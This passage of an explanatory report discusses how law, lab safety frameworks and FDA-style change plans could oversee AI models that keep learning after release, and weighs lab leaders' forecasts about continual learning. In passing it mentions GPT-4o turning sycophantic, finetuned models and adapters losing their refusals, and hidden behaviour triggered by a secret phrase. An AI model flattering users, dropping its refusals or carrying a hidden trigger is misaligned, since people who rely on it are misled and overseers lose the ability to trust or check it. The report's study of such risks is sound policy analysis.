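The legal difference between a model and a system also affects how the rules treat an AI's stored notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that these notes change a model's input, not the model itself, though they may modify the system around it. The high-risk rules apply to systems, so they could cover a recruitment assistant whose notes had changed its decisions, even if its weights were frozen.

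### California, New York and the companies' own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later finetuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a model can become subject to the law after its first release. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers set their own criteria for what counts as a substantial change and explain them in their published safety frameworks. A developer could therefore treat each of a hundred small updates as insubstantial, unless its framework also compared the latest version with the one covered by its last report.

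New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators revised it to follow California's law closely, so developers in New York will probably face the same question about small updates.

The laboratories' own rules differ on what triggers a new evaluation. Anthropic's earlier policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of accumulated finetuning and similar improvements. Its 2026 policy relies on risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers updates that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold, including small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a further risk assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially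 better.

A fixed schedule suits a learning model better than a trigger based on how much its capabilities have grown, because a developer has to test the model to measure that growth. But hundreds of versions could go live between two reports, as they could between the quarterly inspections that Patel suggested. Capability triggers would also miss some of the worst changes described earlier. GPT-4o became sycophantic, and smaller models lost their refusals, without becoming more capable. A framework for learning models would need a separate trigger for changes in behaviour.

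### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve changes to medical devices before they happen. Congress authorised it in 2022 to approve "predetermined change control plans", which makers submit and the FDA reviews together with the device. The agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

Take software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, whose maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan would have three parts:

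1. **The planned modifications.** The maker states that it will retrain the software on images from new scanners, and what it expects this to improve.
2. **The protocol.** The maker describes how it will collect data, retrain, test and release updates. It might promise to release a version only if it detects at least 92% of strokes overall and 90% in every age group.
3. **The impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications, both separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

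Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without another submission. The maker could not release a version under the plan if it detected only 89% of strokes. Using the software to look for tumours would be a new purpose and need its own review. The maker would also normally need fresh approval to change the retraining method in a way the plan did not allow. The FDA therefore approves a range of changes and a way of checking them, without needing to see every resulting set of weights.

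A plan for a coding model like Composer could work similarly, with fixed data sources, a fixed reward and tests that each version must pass. The precedent is weaker for a general assistant. Stroke software has one task, and doctors can eventually tell whether its answers were right, whereas a general assistant has thousands of tasks, many without agreed answers. Customers would also want it to learn skills that nobody had listed in advance.

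Even an update to a narrow medical device that follows an approved plan can cause problems in other systems. In an example from Schnurr, one hospital system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose one patient's score falls from 0.72 to 0.68, and the alarm system closely monitors only patients who score above 0.70. That patient is now monitored less closely, although nobody has changed the alarm system. Updates to a general model could have such effects in every product that relies on it.

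### Four ways to run a learning model

A developer could release only checkpoints that had passed a full evaluation. This would catch broad losses of ability, weaker refusals and any dangerous skill that the tests covered. It would miss behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase, and faults that nobody had thought to test for, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The main drawback is delay. If a full evaluation took two weeks and the developer trained a new version every five hours, it would have 67 newer versions by the time the results arrived. It could discard most of them and release one every two weeks. That would still be much more frequent than OpenAI's last two system cards, which were 75 days apart, and probably frequent enough for lessons that stay useful for months.

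A developer could release updates sooner by limiting how much each one may change the model and running a short test before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring changes in a model's capabilities by adding up the differences across several areas. Suppose a model scores 60 in each of four areas, then rises to 63 in one and falls to 57 in another. Its average is unchanged, but the total difference is 6. Small changes can add up over many updates, so the developer also needs to limit the total difference from the last fully tested version.

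Capability scores can miss narrow changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe a method that compares two models' answers question by question and corrects for agreement by chance. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. The result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues measure abilities and leave tendencies, which include refusals, to future work.

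Short tests can also miss rare failures. If a model passes all of 300 independent tests, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time on requests like those. The developer needs about 30,000 tests to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 requests. If the model is updated every five hours, the developer would have to run about 53 million tests a year, compared with about 526,000 at 300 tests per update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests also checking the internal mechanisms behind refusals, which might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. If researchers had identified, say, 50 relevant features in the network, software could check them after every update. The Initiative acknowledges that researchers do not yet have mature tools for tracking such features as a model learns.

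Another design keeps what the model learns from each customer in a separate module, such as an adapter, and freezes the shared model. This confines mistakes and attacks to one customer, and the developer can remove a faulty module without disturbing the rest. But a module can still weaken the shared model's refusals, as an adapter trained on harmless examples did in the earlier experiments. The developer would have to test the shared model with each module, pay to store and run the modules, and give up most of the benefit of learning from all customers together.

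Finally, a developer could monitor the model in use and restore an earlier version when it crossed a preset limit, such as a rise in dangerous answers. This can catch faults that depend on real users or other software, which tests before release tend to miss. However, the developer would act only after some harm had occurred, and some of that harm may be permanent. Developers also can't rely on complaints to detect harms that please users, such as flattery. Apart from the need to store old checkpoints, the main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a person or program has to examine users' conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned, which would help investigators find the cause of a fault but would contain more sensitive material from those conversations.

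A developer of one shared model could reasonably combine these measures by running a full evaluation every few weeks, briefly checking each update in between, comparing every version with the last fully tested one, and keeping that tested version ready to restore. Regulators could approve this procedure in advance, much as the FDA approves a change plan, and inspect the records at random. The procedure would be considerably weaker for private copies.

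### Why private versions are harder to inspect

A single evaluation covers every customer when they all share one model. If there are 10,000 private versions instead, an inspector who tests 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of them. If only five versions are faulty, the chance is about 5%, and finding one does not reveal which others have the same problem. Caputo suggests that regulators could group similar models together. Even copies that start from the same model may be hard to group, because what they learn from their customers could make them differ.

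Monitoring would also take longer to reveal a fault in a private copy of a model, because each copy has fewer conversations. Suppose a fault produces one harmful answer in every 10,000 conversations, and the monitor detects a tenth of harmful answers. A shared model with a million conversations a day would produce 10 warnings a day, while a private copy with 100 conversations a day would produce one about every three years. The private copy would also do far less harm in that time, so private copies are not necessarily more dangerous. But a law firm or hospital might have a serious problem for a long time without anyone noticing, and might not want outsiders to read the records that could reveal it.

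Automated tests would help if the developer hosted every copy of the model, because it could run the same questions on each one. But the developer could not easily write tests for what each customer had taught its copy, and it could not run even the standard tests if customers kept the weights on their own computers. Wilf-Townsend therefore expects the details of enforcement to depend on where the learning takes place.

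His example of an insurance agent shows how uncertain responsibility could become. A laboratory trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate against clients. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a third party that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. If the software company had planned for this kind of learning and the change stayed within the planned limits, the company would remain the provider. If the change went beyond those limits, it is unclear whether an agent who had only used the product would count as having modified it. The agent may not know that the product has changed. It would make more sense to hold the software company responsible, at least while it hosts the agent's copy, because it chose how the product learns and can test it or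 restore an earlier version.

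## What laboratory leaders have said, and how much it counts as evidence

Rules for models that learn from use would be urgent if a leading laboratory already had a good method. Outsiders can't see the laboratories' experiments, so they look for clues in interviews with their leaders. Some of the best-known remarks have changed as people repeated them.

In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that premiered on July 30, 2025, Dario Amodei said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). Transformer quoted the remark in January 2026 as "we have some evidence to suggest" and dated it to August. Amodei compared the problem to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning overcame it. He thought scale and a slightly different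 way of thinking would similarly solve continual learning. But his main answer was that language models would transform the economy even if nobody ever solved it. He said that ten million Nobel laureates who could not absorb anything new would still make many breakthroughs in biology.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted on the No Priors podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that "three or four or five" big papers were still needed, as Transformer reports.

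Ilya Sutskever said in December 2024 that pretraining in its existing form would end. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He thought 100 times more scale would make models different but would not transform everything.

Amodei has consistently defended scaling. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build more advanced models. In an excerpt posted by the blogger Simon Willison, Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on but was not certain of. In February 2026, he told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei* that pretraining was still bringing gains and that reinforcement learning was scaling in the same way.

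The table gives the position on December 2, 2026.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Kind of claim | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | November 2024 | He would bet on scaling laws continuing | Forecast | Models have kept improving, partly through new methods |
| Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | December 2024 | Pretraining as then known will end | Forecast | Reinforcement learning has grown, but laboratories still credit pretraining with gains |
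| Amodei | July 30, 2025 | There is "maybe some evidence" that continual learning is easier than it seems | Unpublished result | Anthropic has not said what the evidence was |
| Sutskever | November 25, 2025 | The age of scaling has given way to an age of research | Definition | Laboratories have continued to do both |
| Sutskever | November 25, 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away | Forecast | Due between 2030 and 2045 |
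| Dwarkesh Patel, interviewer | December 2025 | Laboratories will release something in 2026 that they call continual learning | Forecast | True only if start-ups count as laboratories |
| Andrej Karpathy, founding member of OpenAI | By January 2026 | The solution is "three or four or five" big papers away | Forecast | It has no deadline |
| Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic | By January 2026 | Continual learning will be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Forecast | No public system has done this |
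| Amodei | February 2026 | Anthropic is working on it and has a good chance of solving it in a year or two | Plan and forecast | Open until February 2028 |

### Results, forecasts, plans and definitions

Claims about unpublished results are the hardest for outsiders to judge. Amodei did not describe his possible evidence, and when Kantrowitz asked why Claude was so good at programming, he said that Anthropic doesn't talk about it externally. Sutskever told Patel that SSI had made "quite good progress" over the past year, but he would not explain his ideas about how people learn. Both companies have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but outsiders can't tell how strong a result is if they know only that it exists.

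Amodei's claim about reinforcement learning is easier to check because, as he pointed out, other companies have published similar results. They found that a model's score rises roughly with the logarithm of its training time. If, for example, training ten times as long raised a model's score from 40 to 55, another tenfold increase would raise it to 70, so each 15-point gain would need ten times as much training as the last. An optimist who says the trend shows no sign of ending and a sceptic who says the next gain will be very expensive can therefore both be right. Amodei and Sutskever may disagree less about the trend than about whether continuing it is the best use of a laboratory's money.

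A forecast needs a date and a statement of what would count as success. Karpathy's remark has no date, since three papers could take one year or twenty. Douglas named a year but, in the words that people quote, did not say what would count as success. "A good chance" is also hard to mark as right or wrong. Amodei's even odds on an AI video editor within one to three years were more precise, but it would take several such forecasts to judge whether his odds are reliable.

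A company's plans are evidence of what it is trying to do, but they can change. In November 2024 Anthropic still intended to release a model called Opus 3.5, although Amodei would not commit to a timetable. In July 2025, when he went through the company's recent coding models, the only Opus he named was 4.0. SSI's plans could change too. Sutskever said that the company might give up going straight to superintelligence if timelines turn out to be long.

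Sutskever blames the terms "AGI" and "pretraining" for the aim of building a finished system, and he tries to redirect the field by dividing its history into three ages. Definitions like these can change what people work on without being true or false. The three ages include a claim about how much scaling can still do, but their dates can't be tested.

OpenAI has offered a definition that might help test claims about pretraining. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published after the company's September 2026 pause, it calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ" and says it has decided to publish its progress on this measure. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next token:

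perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A model with an average loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of about 2, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity. A long series of perplexity measurements on the same text would show directly whether larger pretraining runs were still helping, whereas benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning and extra computation at run time. The series would provide little evidence about whether a model could learn a job. OpenAI also wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to set shared safety thresholds.

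### One term for several abilities

Some of these people would disagree about whether continual learning had been solved even if they agreed about what a system could do. If Anthropic released a model with a context of 100 million words, which Amodei says is roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, it might remember everything a colleague had told it without changing its weights. Amodei lists longer contexts among the ways to solve continual learning, so he could reasonably say that Anthropic had succeeded. Bing Liu, the textbook's author, would probably say that the problem was still unsolved. He told Transformer that human-level learning requires a system to collect its own training data, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and take in new information without overwriting old memories.

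Amodei's usage is common. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the field now largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing context. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that a "prosaic" version, based on better notes and better use of them, will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Its author observes that Claude ignores an irrelevant note about an apple, while another model, Kimi K2.5, always mentions it. Better use of notes is real progress, but it would not satisfy someone who expects continual learning to change the model's weights.

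Specialists also disagree about which difficulties matter. Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that the field concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Shibhansh Dohare, who studies continual and reinforcement learning, told Transformer that many people who post about AI are thinking only of language models, while many academics are thinking of all AI systems, including robots. A robot can encounter far more kinds of situation than a system that only reads and writes. The few papers Karpathy mentioned might therefore be enough for an office assistant but far too few for a robot.

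The term "scaling" causes similar confusion. Kantrowitz asked Amodei whether his focus on scale made him overlook the view of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that human-level AI might need a couple of new techniques. Amodei replied that Anthropic develops new techniques every day and changes Claude's architecture, data and training methods with each version. If those changes count as scaling, he and Hassabis may be describing the same research programme.

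But Amodei and Sutskever would disagree even if they defined learning the same way, because they expect different results from another few years of the current approach. Amodei thinks existing methods may be enough to produce the country of geniuses he describes, and he gives a 90% chance that it will exist within ten years. Sutskever told Patel that what people are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out".

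### What each speaker knows and gains

Amodei can see Anthropic's training runs, including failures that the company never publishes. When he told Kantrowitz that he saw no diminishing returns, he limited the claim to Anthropic's models. But he no longer follows every technical detail, so a researcher such as Douglas may know more about a particular method. Their statements can't replace the results, but both men have seen evidence that outside critics have not.

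They also work for a company that benefits if people believe them. By July 2025 Anthropic had raised a little under $20 billion, and Amodei said his pitch to investors was that it could build better models for the same money. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public, as Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #195*. An investor who thought frozen models would never master whole jobs might pay less for those shares. Amodei has suggested both that continual learning is unnecessary and that it is nearly solved, and Anthropic therefore gains if investors believe either claim.

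A company's spending can show how far it trusts its own forecasts. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as it could if it expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei answered that he was less sure how quickly the revenue would follow. He said that if he bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year for the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* notes that the company's actions did not seem to fully reflect his optimism, but accepts that a firm growing that fast has to be careful. Anthropic has since made more than $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, according to its share-sale filing. That figure is a total, not annual spending, but few companies would commit so much for publicity.

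Sutskever knows what SSI has found, and his years at OpenAI give him unusual experience of how research succeeds. He knows less about rival laboratories, so his judgement about where the whole field is heading is partly an outsider's. When he told Patel that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, and that laboratories now used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, he was relying on what people said on Twitter.

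SSI needs investors to believe that a new approach can beat larger rivals. Sutskever told Patel that research does not require the most computing power. He said that AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep-learning boom, needed only two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became famous because people tested it at ever larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. This history supports his claim that a small company can discover something important, but it doesn't show that SSI has done so or could develop such a discovery without far more money.

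Investors have since given SSI much more. Sutskever said in November 2025 that it had raised $3 billion. Singh, citing The Economist in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts the total at $8 billion after a $5 billion investment from Nvidia. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at $7 billion. In July 2026 SSI gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). This access fits Sutskever's description of an age of research with big computers. Nvidia's investment is weaker support for his ideas than it might seem, because the company sells chips to laboratories on both sides of the argument.

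SSI is one of many new laboratories that investors are funding to try new approaches. Singh reports that 29 new laboratories had raised $23 billion over two years and that less than 35% of them had released a commercial product, so at least 19 had nothing on sale for outsiders to judge. Not all of them are working on continual learning, but those that are can raise money by claiming that existing models lack it. Trajectory, which retrains open models on customers' feedback, has 18 employees and raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Inc. Russia. Its rivals include Thinking Machines Lab, Prime Intellect and Applied Compute. Nvidia is both an investor in Trajectory and a customer, so its use of the product is not fully independent evidence that the product works.

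The venture firm Sequoia Capital led that funding round and published an interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, in which Richard Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed want to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton has decades of relevant research experience, and others can test his algorithm on large models, but his claim is a forecast until someone succeeds at that scale.

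Patel has no access to laboratories' secret results, and he has built part of his reputation on the importance of continual learning. His sponsors have interests too. One of them, Labelbox, advertises reinforcement learning tasks and environments on his podcast, but Patel contradicts it by arguing that training on such tasks will not produce a worker who can learn a job.

Interests of this kind are hard to avoid. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, which compares 2025 interviews with the heads of SSI, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes all three as shaped by the positions they occupy. But a claim that profits the speaker can still be true. Amodei told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that when he entered the field in 2014 everyone said researchers lacked the algorithms they needed. He bet on scale and has been largely right so far.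 Ignoring everyone with a stake would also mean ignoring almost everyone who has worked with the most capable unreleased models.

Amodei's forecasts have a reasonable record, though some are hard to score. Patel reminded him of his 2023 prediction that within three years people would struggle to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thought this had come true, but said he had expected such a model to automate much more office work. A forecast about learning on the job could also come true without the consequences people expect.

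Amodei's forecast about programming is harder to assess because he did not specify how to measure it. In 2025 he said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and in February 2026 he told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and at some of its customers. In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at more than 80%. Both statements can be true, since "more than 80%" includes 90%, and the share of lines written may differ from the share merged.

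### Forecasts due by the end of 2026

Douglas did not supply a test for his forecast. A reasonable test for a satisfying solution has four conditions: a released model's weights change through use, it gets better at unfamiliar work over at least several weeks, it keeps its earlier abilities, and people outside the company can confirm all this. No public system met that test on December 2, 2026, the day Tech.eu reported that firms' models still do not learn continuously. Cursor's Composer comes closest, but the company's engineers control its training and it specialises in code. The Rio Times notes that the gains from November's self-editing model did not accumulate from one session to the next.

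A more generous test would allow longer contexts and notes, and require only that the system become clearly more useful over repeated tasks. Current products partly pass this test, but the best frontier system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement, which few employers would find satisfying. With four weeks of the year left, Douglas's forecast therefore looks wrong on either test. Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic has an unreleased solution, but if that possibility were enough to make the forecast correct, no public evidence could ever have shown it to be wrong.

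Patel's forecast was less demanding, since it required only some progress that the laboratories would call continual learning. His essay was about the leading developers, and on that stricter and more natural reading the forecast has not come true. None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appears to have released a product under that name by December 2, though Meta came close with a memory feature it named Active Memory. If one of the four had called its memory feature continual learning, Patel would have been right about the name, but people would still have had to decide whether the feature was the kind of progress he meant. If "laboratories" includes start-ups, his forecast was right, because Trajectory sells retraining as continual learning and The Memory Company uses the term for stored rules.

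In early August 2026, the fund manager Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). On August 25, Martin Casado of the venture firm a16z said he had just gained access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name it, but a16z is an investor in SSI, and many people guessed that he meant SSI's model. The same day, the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on what he called an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the top group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. In October, Singh was still describing SSI by its goal and its funding, without mentioning a released model. Delays are common and are weak evidence about whether the research works, but they do show that even people with privileged access can be wrong about a release date.

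Anthropic had also predicted systems with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel laureates by late 2026 or early 2027, and the deadline for that forecast has not fully passed. Amodei has offered a test for his version of it. He told Patel that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses in a data center existed.

### How far a forecast should move

A statement should move a forecast only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that Anthropic's private results were good enough to lead to a working method, and thought a chief executive in Amodei's position would say "maybe some evidence" 80% of the time if they were that good and 50% of the time if they were not. The remark multiplies the forecaster's odds of 1 to 4 by 80/50, or 1.6, which raises the probability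 to about 29%.

Treating Douglas's forecast as independent evidence of equal strength would raise the estimate to 39%. But Douglas works for the same company and may have had the same results in mind, so his forecast should add much less. The estimate should then fall because no public system appeared in the following year. If good results had a 40% chance of leading to such a system by December 2026, and weaker results only a 10% chance, its absence multiplies the odds by 60/90. This lowers the probability from 29% to 21%, almost exactly where it began. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a vague remark and an unfulfilled forecast should leave a careful reader's opinion roughly unchanged.

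Admissions that are inconvenient for the speaker deserve more weight. In July 2025 Amodei gave a 20 to 25% chance that models would stop improving sometime in the next two years. Sutskever, who was running a company with no product, said his goal might take 20 years and conceded that rivals could earn "stupendous revenue" even if their methods stalled. The points on which the two men agree are also more reliable than the claims each makes to promote his own approach. Although they run competing companies, both expect current methods to bring further gains and think machines can eventually learn as well as people do.

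A forecaster of capabilities should therefore rely mainly on public trends for the next year or two. Those trends already include the effects of scaling, so adding the leaders' confidence in scaling would largely double-count it. The leaders' statements are more useful for the longer term. They justify assigning a substantial chance to a new learning method within five years, but give no good reason to pick a particular year or to assume the method will change the weights of a model used by the public.

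The exact probability matters less to someone preparing for risk. Suppose that regulators need 18 months to work out how to test a model that keeps learning, and that there is a 20% chance of a laboratory releasing one within two years. If that chance is spread evenly over time, there is about a 15% chance that the model will arrive before the tests are ready. If the two-year chance is 29% instead, the chance of the model arriving first is about 22%. Either figure is high enough to justify starting now. Sutskever also expects the first company with such a learner to show its rivals that "something different is possible", even if they can't immediately see how it works. Regulators who waited for the first release might therefore soon have several models to test.
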